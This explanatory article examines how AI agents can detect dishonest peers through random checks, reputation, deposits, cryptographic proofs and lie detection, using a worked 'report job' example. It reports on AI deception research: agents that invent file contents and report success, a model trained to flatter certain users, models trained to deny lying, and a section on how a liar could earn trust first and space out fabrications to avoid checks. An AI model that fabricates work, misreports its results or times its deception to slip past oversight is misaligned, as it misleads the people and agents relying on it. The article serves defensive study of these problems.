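# How AI agents can detect and respond to dishonest peers: checking, reputation and deposits

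## What dishonesty between AI agents is, and how it differs from error

Dishonesty between AI agents means one agent misleading another to benefit itself or its operator. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts over several steps for someone and deals with other agents as it does so. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes how agents have begun to hand work to one another, and how public directories have started to appear where any party can list an agent for others to hire. The hiring agent did not build the one it hires and cannot look inside it.

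In Mittal's example of a contract review, a planning agent needs a summary of the indemnification clauses, which settle who compensates whom for a loss. It hires an agent that lists this skill and gets back a well-organised summary that misstates the clauses. No error message appears, and the planner copies the mistake into the final document. The hired agent was weak at the task rather than dishonest, but a dishonest agent would have looked the same to the planner.

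*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) distinguishes closed systems, such as a team of agents designed for one task, from open ones, where agents with private information may have competing objectives. A false statement within a closed team is usually a fault to repair, but in an open system someone may be profiting from it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists "commitment and trust" among seven risk factors and discusses deception under a different one, information asymmetry. The separation makes sense because a deal can collapse without anybody lying. It can collapse because one side doubts that the other will do its part, and that doubt may be about competence as much as honesty. An honest agent with no way to prove itself loses the deal too. Hammond and colleagues expect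 trust between agents to start low because agents can persuade, deceive and hide what they do, and because an operator can deploy them remotely and create or destroy them easily.

One answer is for an agent to bind itself in a way others find credible, so that breaking its word is impossible or would leave it worse off. Software can make some commitments more reliably than people can. For example, an AI system could commit to erasing a secret. But the same ability makes threats credible, and ransomware works better when the hacker can bind himself to restore the data on payment. Partly for this reason, Hammond and colleagues also point to institutions, including unique identifiers for agents, which others could use to build records of conduct. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* observes that agents mostly don't yet have equivalents of the norms, laws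 and institutions that help people cooperate.

### What counts as dishonest

An agent is dishonest when it conveys something that its own information contradicts or does not support, in a way that serves its goal. Its operator may have given it that goal. The clearest form is fabrication, in which the agent makes up facts or work and presents them as real.

Dishonesty in this sense covers more than lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. Read strictly, this definition makes it impossible to lie to a robot, because the speaker must believe the listener is a person. But one can deceive anything capable of having beliefs, including by means of a true statement, a disguise or silence.

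Belief and intention are hard to apply to a language model, so researchers use substitutes. For belief, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer a model gives when it is not under pressure to lie. The test first puts the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood and records its statement. It then asks about the same matter three times in neutral terms, adds two indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no, and records "no belief" if the answers disagree. The benchmark counts a statement that contradicts the model's own belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy.

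Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced these, and the correlations don't show that compute is the cause. If the pattern holds, though, a stronger seller will make fewer mistakes without telling fewer lies, so a larger share of its false statements will be lies.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a behavioural test of intention by Ward and colleagues. To apply it to a false delivery note from the seller's agent, suppose that the buyer would have believed the work was done whatever the note said. If an accurate note would then have suited the agent just as well, the agent sent the false one to produce that belief, and the belief counts as intended. Accidental misleading fails the test and so is not deception.

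*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception without referring to intention. It counts a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and by doing so benefits the sender, or could. To distinguish deception from error, it uses three signs of strategy: the false signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes the receiver's belief and action. A buyer can't observe any of these signs from a single delivery, because detecting them requires repeated dealings or laboratory experiments.

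Defining deception by its effects misses the distinction that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) draw between conditioned and tactical deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A dog that whines at the door may only have learned that whining gets it let into the garden, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Telling the two apart requires changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes with them, which is often hard with language models.

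A buyer left with a worthless document loses the same amount whether the agent fabricated it out of trained habit or because it expected to get away with it, but the reason affects how penalties work. An agent that expected to get away with it may stop once it expects a penalty. One that fabricates out of habit will probably continue until its operator, who bears the cost, changes or replaces it.

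### Four causes of the same false statement

Suppose a seller's agent delivers a market study that incorrectly lists a supplier as holding a safety certificate. The buyer's agent may discover that the supplier has no certificate, but that alone won't show how the incorrect claim got into the study.

The seller's agent may have searched the register, found no certificate, and lied that there was one, because a clean study was more likely to bring payment.

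The agent may instead have made a mistake, such as misreading the register or confusing two firms with similar names. Mittal calls a result "confident-wrong" when it is fluent, well formed and incorrect, with no sign of doubt. He regards it as the honest statement of a mistaken belief and as the characteristic failure of agent networks. Such errors compound, so three agents in a chain, each right 85% of the time, produce a correct final answer only about 61% of the time. A second opinion helps less than one would hope, because agents with the same training data tend to fail on the same inputs.

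A single transaction can also involve both error and dishonesty. In Mittal's contract story, the summary may have been an innocent error, but the advertisement that won the job was dishonest if the operator listed a skill it knew its agent lacked.

The falsehood may instead come from the operator. If the operator orders its agent to claim a certificate that the agent knows is missing, the agent is dishonest on instruction, and a complaint should reach the operator. But an operator can also mislead its own agent. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model, in its standing instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, and they think the instruction had changed what the model believed. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Similarly, if a seller's agent passes on a forged certificate that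 its operator gave it as real, the agent's claim matches its own information, so only the operator is dishonest.

The last possibility is that an attacker has taken the agent over. Hammond and colleagues collect demonstrations of this from 2024. In one, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through the routine exchanges of a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only logarithmically with its size. In another, researchers altered an agent's internal parameters so that it treated false information as knowledge, which then spread to other agents through group chats. An agent in that state would pass any test that compares its statements with its beliefs. Blacklisting it may still protect the buyer. Whether its operator deserves a penalty depends on how well the operator guarded it, which can't be inferred from a false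 statement about a certificate.

### Hard cases for the definition

A true statement can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. A seller's agent misleads in the same way if it writes "we consulted the national register this year" when it did so for another client. Philosophers call such a statement a palter, and the traditional definition of lying excludes it. It is still dishonest, because the definition of dishonesty depends on what the agent conveys. Measured rates of lying will tend to miss palters. Ren and colleagues, for instance, count explicit falsehoods but not omissions.

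It is less clear whether bluffing in a negotiation is dishonest. A negotiator who says "That is the highest I can go" could often go higher. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that this is not a lie between two hardened negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates his limit, because neither is vouching for the truth of what he says. Roy Sorensen still calls it a bald-faced lie. For agents, the sensible test is whether the listener will take the remark at face value. If two trading agents both ignore stated limits, stating a limit conveys nothing. But an agent acting for a first-time buyer may well believe the figure, and then the bluff is dishonest. The rules of a market may still permit it, as the rules of poker do. Whether conduct is dishonest is therefore a separate question from whether it deserves a sanction, meaning any disadvantage that others impose on the agent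 or its operator because of that conduct.

How often AI agents appear to lie depends heavily on what researchers count as a lie. In the game studied in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced their next move, and the researchers compared each announcement with what the agent then did. They found that 44% of announcements proved false when agents had no permission to lie, and 65% when they had it. In most of these cases, the agent either did not carry out an attack it had threatened or attacked a different target. The researchers count all such mismatches as deception, but some agents may have changed their minds by the next turn, so the figures probably overstate deliberate lying.

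A confident guess can also be dishonest. Suppose Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it is not. Several philosophers say that he deceived her, even though he never asserted anything he believed to be false, and the words "does not support" in the definition cover his case. A seller's agent is likewise dishonest if it fills a gap in a table with a plausible number to make the work look complete, unless it labels the number as an estimate. Chen and colleagues are more lenient. They class indifference to the truth as deception only where the resulting gain is reliable and repeated, and otherwise as a by-product of training. Their rule may be safer for deciding whether to accuse an agent over a single delivery, since the agent may have mistaken its guess for knowledge.

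### Hidden types and hidden actions

Economists studied the problem of dishonest strangers long before AI agents existed, and they divided it into two parts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies both parts to agents that delegate to one another.

Adverse selection is the problem that arises when people don't know what kind of party they are dealing with. The standard example is George Akerlof's used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average further. Mittal predicts the same decline in agent directories, where a reliable agent and one that exaggerates its abilities publish identical listings and the reliable one earns nothing extra.

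Moral hazard is the problem that arises when one party hires another and cannot see what it does. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner cannot watch the miner. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner expects a profit of 1,000. A bonus of 100 for a good find makes effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the expected profit to about 1,433, even though the owner still cannot see the work. An AI agent can hide what it has read during the task, the numerical parameters that produce its behaviour, and some or all of its reasoning.

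The two problems are less distinct with agents than with people, because an agent's character can change overnight and a person's fairly reliably does not. Mittal points out that a provider may swap the model behind an unchanged listing, so what a buyer learned last week about the agent's type no longer holds.

A buyer's agent can run a costly test of a peer's claim or work, keep or consult a record of its past conduct, or require security, such as a deposit that the peer forfeits if it fails. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes two effects of reputation: it informs employers about whom they are hiring, and it gives agents that want more work a reason to behave well. In Mittal's theoretical model, these responses succeed when keeping up an overclaim through tests and later dealings costs more than the one-off gain from it. He reports no new measurements.

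Checks, reputation records and deposits can each miss a liar or accuse an honest peer. A check may pass fabricated work or reject sound work. A record may give a cheat a good reputation or a careful seller a bad one, and a deposit may go back to the wrong party. False accusations can also bring back adverse selection, because they reduce the earnings of honest sellers, who already bear the cost of doing the work, and give them a reason to leave.

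### The report job

Most of the later discussion of checks, records and deposits depends on sums of money and error rates, so we will use one small transaction with fixed, invented figures as an example. In this example, called the report job, a buyer's agent orders a written report from a seller's agent that it does not know.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Value of an honest report to the buyer | 150 |
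| Price | 100 |
| Seller's cost of honest work | 60 |
| Seller's profit from honest work | 40 |
| Cost of a fabricated report to the seller, and its value to the buyer | 0 |
| Seller's extra gain from cheating, if paid | 60 |
| Cost of one check to the buyer | 10 |
| Detection rate (*d*): share of fabricated reports that fail the check | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (*f*): share of honest reports that fail the check | 5% |

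An honest report that fails the check because of a mistake belongs to the 5%, since the check detects faults in the work but not their cause. The buyer pays nothing for work that fails the check, unless a different rule is stated.

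## How often to check a peer's work

Ronald Reagan learned the Russian proverb "Trust, but verify" from the writer Suzanne Massie and repeated it in his disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. He quoted it in December 1987, when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let each country inspect the other's missile sites.

Verification costs money, so a buyer has to decide how often to check. Checking every delivery wastes money if nearly all sellers are honest, but if the buyer never checks, a seller can fabricate work without penalty. The right amount of checking depends on two break-even points, one for the buyer and one for the seller. These and the other calculations for the report job below use that example's invented figures.

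### When a check pays for the buyer

When a buyer cannot influence a seller's behaviour, checking an honest report on a single delivery lowers the buyer's average gain by 12.5. Without a check, the buyer gains 50, which is the value of 150 less the price of 100. With a check, the report passes only 95% of the time, so the average gain falls to 47.5, and the check itself costs 10, leaving 37.5.

If the report is fabricated, a buyer who doesn't check it loses the 100 it paid. A check costs 10 and misses 20% of fabrications, which adds an average loss of 20. A buyer who checks therefore loses 30 on average, 70 less than one who doesn't.

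Write *q* for the chance that the seller fabricated the report. The check pays when

70*q* > 12.5(1 − *q*), or *q* > 12.5 / 82.5 ≈ 15%.

Below 15%, the buyer does better to accept the report unchecked, even though it will sometimes pay for a fabrication. Above about 56%, the buyer loses money on average even if it checks, so it should not order.

The break-even chance of fabrication, above which a check is worthwhile, falls as the sums at stake grow. If every sum in the job except the cost of the check were ten times larger, the buyer should check once the chance of fabrication passed about 4%. A seller's good record on small jobs is therefore a weaker reason to skip the check on a large one.

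### How much checking keeps a seller honest

A seller that calculates will compare what honest work and fabrication bring in. Let *c* be the share of jobs that the buyer checks. An honest seller earns 40 per job, less the payments it loses to false alarms. These cost it 5*c* on average, because a check fails one honest report in twenty and each failure costs the full price of 100. A fabricator has no expenses and collects 100, less 80*c* for the fabrications that fail a check. Honest work pays at least as well when

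40 − 5*c* ≥ 100 − 80*c*, or *c* ≥ 60 / 75 = 80%.

In general, the buyer must check a share of jobs equal to the seller's extra gain from cheating divided by (*d* − *f*) × price, which here is 60 / (0.75 × 100). Deterrence depends on the gap between the detection rate (*d*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*), so a check that failed 80% of both fabricated and honest reports would give the seller no reason to do the work.

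A buyer can check at most 100% of jobs, so the gap has to be at least 0.6 in this example. Suppose a cheaper test catches 60% of fabrications and fails 5% of honest reports, a gap of 0.55. The buyer would gain by using it whenever the chance of fabrication exceeded 20%, but the test would be too weak to deter the seller, who would still earn more by fabricating even if the buyer tested every delivery.

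The required rate of 80% is high because a seller that fails a check loses only the payment. If it also forfeited a deposit, the buyer could check less often. This calculation applies only to sellers that respond to incentives, so for an agent that fabricates out of habit, only the buyer's 15% matters.

### Why neither side settles down

Given the two break-even points, no fixed pair of choices by buyer and seller is stable. If sellers are always honest, the buyer saves money by not checking. Sellers then gain by fabricating, which makes checking worthwhile again.

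In the stable outcome, sellers fabricate about 15% of reports and buyers check 80% of all reports. At those rates the buyer makes about 27 per job whether or not it checks, and the seller makes 36 whether or not it cheats, so neither gains by changing. The 15% could come from one seller that cheats occasionally or from a minority of sellers that always cheat.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution among the applications. In the mixed outcome, each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the cost of a check halves to 5, fabrication falls to about 9%, but buyers still check 80% of jobs because the seller's payoffs haven't changed. Even if checks were free, fabrication would be 3%, since false alarms would still make the buyer reject some good reports.

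The buyer does much better if it can commit in advance to how often it will check. If it commits to checking slightly more than 80% of jobs, and sellers believe it, they earn more on every job by being honest than by fabricating. The buyer does almost no extra checking, and its average gain rises from 27 to about 40 because it no longer pays for fabrications. Von Stengel calls this arrangement "inspector leadership" and traces it to work by Maschler in 1966. His proof covers any game with this structure in which the inspector prefers the other side to comply. The report job meets that condition, even when the check can make errors.

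The buyer's promise to check at a set rate is hard to keep. Once sellers are honest, each check costs the buyer 12.5 and finds only false alarms, so it is tempted to stop. Von Stengel's inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a device whose odds the other side can verify. A buyer's agent could similarly let a random number, which a third party publishes after each delivery, decide whether it checks. Sellers could then confirm that it kept to its rate.

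The seller also shouldn't be able to predict which jobs the buyer will check. In the sequential games that von Stengel studies, the inspector has a limited number of inspections and the other side can count them. Once they run out, the other side violates in every remaining period as long as it has something to gain. A buyer with eight checks for ten reports should therefore not use them all on the first eight. In von Stengel's smallest case, with two periods, one inspection, and a penalty as large as the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first period only a third of the time.

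### How language models adjust their checking

The calculations so far treat each job separately, but agents that deal with the same peer repeatedly can learn about it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how six language models changed their checking as they learned about a peer. When an agent could pay to check a teammate's work but chose not to, Chen inferred that it trusted the teammate.

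Four agents, A to D, try to escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the rest score nothing.

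Copies of the model under test played A, B and C. D followed a script that fixed when it would be wrong. The other agents had to infer D's failures from a disagreement over D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models check often regardless of who their teammates are. To separate this tendency from trust, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. Chen counts it as trust when a model checks less than this baseline. The table gives Chen's averages per game.

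| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 only | Share of checks aimed at D: no memory, then after the game 1 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7%, 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3%, 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24%, 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14%, 20% |
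| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26%, 22% |

The first four models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when their teammate was always right. GPT-5.4-mini also cut its checking, but from an already low level, and Chen's main text and appendix differ on whether that drop could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times a game. Saving coins alone doesn't explain the pattern, because most of the models that cut back when D was reliable checked more when D had failed.

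Models differed in whom they re-checked after a failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D. Opus checked more than it did with a reliable D, but spread the checks over the whole team, including teammates that had never been wrong. Chen describes Sonnet in the same way, but in the table Sonnet's total was the same with or without an early failure. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Sonnet's checks did rise, from 2.20 to 2.87 a game, and Opus's rose from 1.33 to 2.51.

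Within a few games, the models checked a teammate with a clean record less heavily. If the teammate had failed at the start, they reduced their checking more gradually, and most had still not reduced it to the same level by the end of the eleven-game run.

The timing of D's failures also affected how often the models checked it. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D in the games where D was right. When D was wrong in games 1 and 5, the share was only 24%, although the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so after clustered failures the models mainly shifted checks from other peers to D.

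Chen attributes this to the agents carrying a compressed account of events from one game to the next, in which two failures in a row suggest an unreliable teammate but two scattered ones look like isolated slips. This explanation fits the set-up, since each agent kept a running summary between games, but Chen did not test it separately. Two failures in a row may also have been easier to notice, given that the agents never saw D's answers fail.

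Refusing to trust peers lowered survival. Across the runs in which D sometimes failed, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for those running GPT-5.1. Chen attributes 99% of the Flash agents' deaths to rounds in which nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 took more risks, and wrong passwords caused 32% of its agents' deaths, but it had the highest score in every condition.

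This game has severe penalties for delay, so a buyer with no deadline would lose less by hesitating. Flash may simply be worse at the game, so its results don't prove that heavy checking caused the indecision. The ranking of the middle models is more useful for choosing a checking rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best score when D was always right but fell to near the bottom when D failed repeatedly, while Sonnet scored lower in the easy condition and stayed steadier in the hard ones. As with the buyer in the report job, the best checking rate for these agents depended on how often the peer failed.

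These results come from small samples: ten runs for each pattern of failures, five with a reliable D, and at least fifty single games for each baseline. The puzzles were one- and two-digit arithmetic. The fall in checking by the four models is statistically significant in Chen's tests, but differences between models are only descriptive.

### A liar that earns trust first

D was unreliable but had no reason to lie, since it had no goal of its own and gained nothing from a wrong answer. Chen's results therefore show how models treat an unreliable teammate, and it is uncertain how far they apply to a dishonest one.

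The results from the first half of the experiment probably also apply to a strategic liar. A liar that begins with good work looks exactly like an honest agent, so the models that relaxed their checks for a reliable D would presumably relax them for the liar too. The later results are less safe to generalize, because D's script ignored whether anyone was checking, while a strategic liar would wait until the checks had stopped.

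In the report job, a dishonest seller loses nothing by working honestly until the buyer checks less, since honest work earns it 36 or more per report. Suppose the buyer starts by checking 80% of deliveries and cuts this by 70%, to 24%, after a run of good ones, which is close to what Opus did. The seller then earns about 81 per report by fabricating and about 39 by working honestly.

Chen's data also suggest how a liar might draw less suspicion when it cheats. It could space out its fabrications, since scattered failures drew less suspicion onto D. An early good record might also help, but only with some models, so a liar couldn't rely on it without knowing which model it faced. In the last three games of a run, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the two failures had come after three good games, and 55% if they had come at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were instead more suspicious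 of a teammate that had first proved reliable (92% against 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% against 21% for Gemini).

A buyer should check a seller with a good record less often, but never stop checking entirely, and should keep the remaining checks random. How often the buyer needs to check depends on what the seller would lose by failing. In the report job, if a seller who failed a check also lost future business worth 80, checking about 44% of jobs would be enough, instead of 80%. The buyer should also check unusually large orders, because a patient liar has the most to gain from them.

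A direct test would replace D with a model that profits from wrong answers and can see how often its teammates check it. Until someone runs that test, Chen's experiment is good evidence that capable models learn to stop checking, but only indirect evidence of how easily a liar could exploit this.

### Proof as a cheaper check

Random checks use a lot of resources, partly because the buyer has to redo some of the seller's work. For some claims, cryptography lets the seller supply evidence that the buyer's agent can test quickly and with almost no error.

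The simplest kind is a signed record. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a text and that nobody has changed it since. Because operators can alter the logs they control, a draft specification filed with the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, proposes that an independent party keep signed records of what an agent did. A seller could not then rewrite its log once a dispute began, though its agent could still have made a false entry at the start.

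A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing the buyer that the seller has data satisfying stated conditions, without revealing the data. Man, Jaffer and colleagues (2025), in *Emission Impossible*, designed such a proof for data centres, which may want to tell customers about their carbon emissions but keep their total energy use secret. The calculation multiplies the carbon emitted per unit of electricity by the centre's total consumption and the customer's share of it. The customer receives the result and a short proof that the centre calculated it correctly from inputs with valid signatures. Producing a convincing proof of a false calculation is practically impossible, so in the terms of the report job, the detection rate for that one statement is close to 100%.

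A related kind of proof would let users confirm which AI model generated a response. According to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*, Anthropic announced an open-source system for this in November 2026. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each model without revealing the model's parameters. This would address Mittal's worry that a provider can swap the model behind an unchanged listing, but it would not show that the response is true, since the advertised model can also fabricate. Anthropic has published working code for parts of the system but no plans to deploy it.

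A proof can cost more than random checks. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing methods can need hundreds of seconds to prove a single response from a model with billions of parameters, so they propose a lighter protocol. In the report job, a perfect proof that replaced the 80% checking would save the two sides 14 per report: 8 in checks and 6 in good reports that the buyer no longer rejects. A proof that cost more than 14 to make and verify would therefore be worse than random checks. Only 4 of the saving would go to the seller, so the buyer would have to contribute to any proof that cost the seller more than 4.

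### Why a proof cannot vouch for the original entry

A proof of a calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. Man and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof checks that the prover knows some values, "but those values could be made up." Their partial remedy is to have someone other than the prover sign each input. For example, a smart meter signs its own readings, the manufacturer vouches for the meter's key, and a recognised authority vouches for the manufacturer.

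This chain still depends on the meter being installed properly and no cable bypassing it. Man and colleagues think the electricity supplier will check this, because it bills from the same readings and would lose money if they were too low. So the evidence is most believable when the first entry comes from a party that would suffer from a false one. They also concede that nobody can validate data a company leaves out, and they expect manual audits to continue.

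The same limits apply to the market study that wrongly listed a supplier as holding a safety certificate. With existing tools, a seller's agent could prove what the register's website returned when it looked the supplier up. That would expose an agent that invented the entry. But if the supplier had obtained the certificate by fraud, the claim would still be misleading even though the proof was valid. The buyer would be trusting the register instead of the seller, which helps only if the register is more reliable.

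The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is trying to extend such proofs to ordinary trade between agents. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, describes it as a collaboration between the University of Cambridge and three partner organisations, with a first grant of £2.4 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The grant is part of a programme of nearly £50 million on secure coordination between AI agents, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists CCTI among the programme's first group of teams.

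Kleppmann's example is a steelmaker that claims low emissions. Testing the steel may reveal the production process, but not how clean the electricity and hydrogen were. The company could instead prove that its bank records are genuine and link each payment to a digital invoice. The invoices would have to show that it bought green hydrogen and renewable electricity, and no coke, the coal product used in conventional steelmaking. It would also have to prove that it wasn't reselling another producer's steel. Each step makes cheating harder, because the company would have to falsify several matching records held by different parties. A purchase through an undisclosed account could still go undetected.

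So far there is mainly the earlier work on data centres, which makes some large simplifications, such as counting only emissions from electricity. Kleppmann wrote in October 2026 that the centre was just getting started. By November, CCTI's website described the infrastructure for proving claims as under development and said the centre was exploring its use in cooperation between agents. The site's central claim, which it presents as a hypothesis, is that agents with such proofs will reach agreements that neither people nor agents without the proofs would reach.

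Two of the centre's plans are directly relevant to how much to check. The first is to develop game-theoretic models that would help agents decide which further evidence is worth getting. This is the same decision the buyer faces in the report job, with proofs added to the options. The second is to build a series of prototypes on language models and measure how much the proofs help agents reach agreement when they don't trust each other. A higher rate of agreement wouldn't by itself show that the proofs led to better deals, because agents that accepted any valid proof would also agree more often with sellers whose signed entries were false. The prototypes would need to include some such sellers and count the bad deals as well as the good ones.

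## How well an agent can tell a lie from a mistake

When a report fails a check, the buyer's agent has to decide whether to treat the seller as a liar. Suppose that sellers in the report job fabricate 10% of their reports. Out of 1,000 reports, 100 are fabricated, and 80 of those fail the check. So do 45 of the 900 honest ones. A report that fails the check therefore has a 64% chance of being fabricated (80 out of 125), and about one accused seller in three is honest. These results come from the example's invented figures.

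The chance that a failed check indicates fabrication depends heavily on how common fabrication is. If sellers fabricated only 1% of reports, a report that failed the same check would have a 14% chance of being fabricated, and most of the accused sellers would be honest.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Of the 100 fabrications, 64 would fail both checks, compared with only about 2 of the 900 honest reports, so a report that failed both would have about a 97% chance of being fabricated. But 36 fabrications would escape accusation instead of 20.

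### Why a second check may add little

Mittal pointed out that similarly trained agents tend to fail on the same inputs. This tendency is strongest when two checkers are built on the same model. For example, if a report cites an obscure but genuine register, a model that has never come across it may reject the citation as invented, and a second copy of the model will probably do the same.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when language models act as judges. They made ten judges out of five small open models, each with two styles of instruction, and had them pick the better of two answers in over 1,100 cases where the right choice was known. The judges' errors had an average correlation (*ρ*) of 0.21, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The number of independent judges that would carry the same evidence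 as *n* correlated ones is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

Hiring a checker from another developer may not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly in 91–93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors, and that models from the same developer share more still, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between developers among their strongest models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes the same problem in a panel of nine judges that was worth about 2.2 independent votes.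 All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

If checks of reports had a correlation of 0.56, a report that failed two of them would have a 74% chance of being fabricated, instead of 97%. The 74% only illustrates the size of the effect, because the judges were comparing answers, not looking for fabrications. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A second check of a different kind is probably better, such as looking up a citation in the register after a model has read the text.

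Even independent checkers will agree about a report that contains a real mistake. Suppose that 3% of honest reports contain an error that any competent check finds, and that the remaining false alarms come from checkers' errors. If a report fails two checks, the chance that it was fabricated is then only 70%. Repeating the check filters out the checkers' errors but not the seller's. To tell a lie from a mistake, the buyer needs evidence about what the seller's agent knew when it wrote the report.

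### Records and changing stories

A buyer usually sees only the messages and deliveries of an agent that belongs to another operator. The buyer can compare these with records that someone else keeps, and the most useful is a record of the information the agent had at the time.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), for example, researchers gave agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks, then broke something in their working environment. Some agents that could not download a file made up its contents, saved them and reported success. A log of the failed download makes an innocent mistake hard to believe. The safety register in the earlier example is weaker evidence because it shows only that the claim was false.

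This method has no general error rate, because its accuracy depends on the records available. A liar that expects the buyer to consult records can keep to statements that no record contradicts. Models may already tend to do this. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study by Milkowski and Weninger in which models playing the game Among Us deceived mostly by equivocating and seldom by lying outright. Other witnesses can fill gaps in the records, but they may have relied on the same faulty source as the seller or have their own reasons to lie.

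A buyer can also check whether an account changes with the audience, by asking again under a second name or comparing answers with other buyers. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained one model to give uncritical praise to the work of anyone who seemed to be an Anthropic researcher and balanced feedback to everyone else. Neither kind of user would notice anything odd alone, but one of each could find the difference by submitting the same work and comparing the feedback.

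Language models also change their answers for innocent reasons. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure. When they had GPT-5 review the apparent lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Many models had seemed to change their answers to please the user, but a hint of the user's opinion sometimes shifted answers at random, towards that opinion or away from it.

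A buyer should ask each version of a question several times before drawing any conclusion from a difference in the answers. A liar that knows about the test can defeat it by telling everyone the same story. This is easy for an agent with a memory, but it means the agent can't tailor the lie to each listener.

### Asking the suspect

Anyone who can message a peer can ask it whether it lied. Hopkins and colleagues tested this method and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

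The large model Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 at detecting its own lies with simple prompts. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the phrasing. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "did you lie?". Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when someone addresses it directly.

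A high score of this kind depends on nobody having prepared the suspect for the question. In Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, the organisers also used models they had fine-tuned to lie in various styles. EleutherAI, a research group that competed and published an account of the contest, reported that a baseline method in which the suspect assessed its own answer scored 0.51. An operator can train its agent to deny everything, as Cooney and colleagues did with 13 models.

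Questions about how a seller's agent did the work are harder to deflect. An agent that consulted the register can say which entry it read and when, while one that made up its answer has to invent these details, and the buyer can check each of them.

### Judging by the wording

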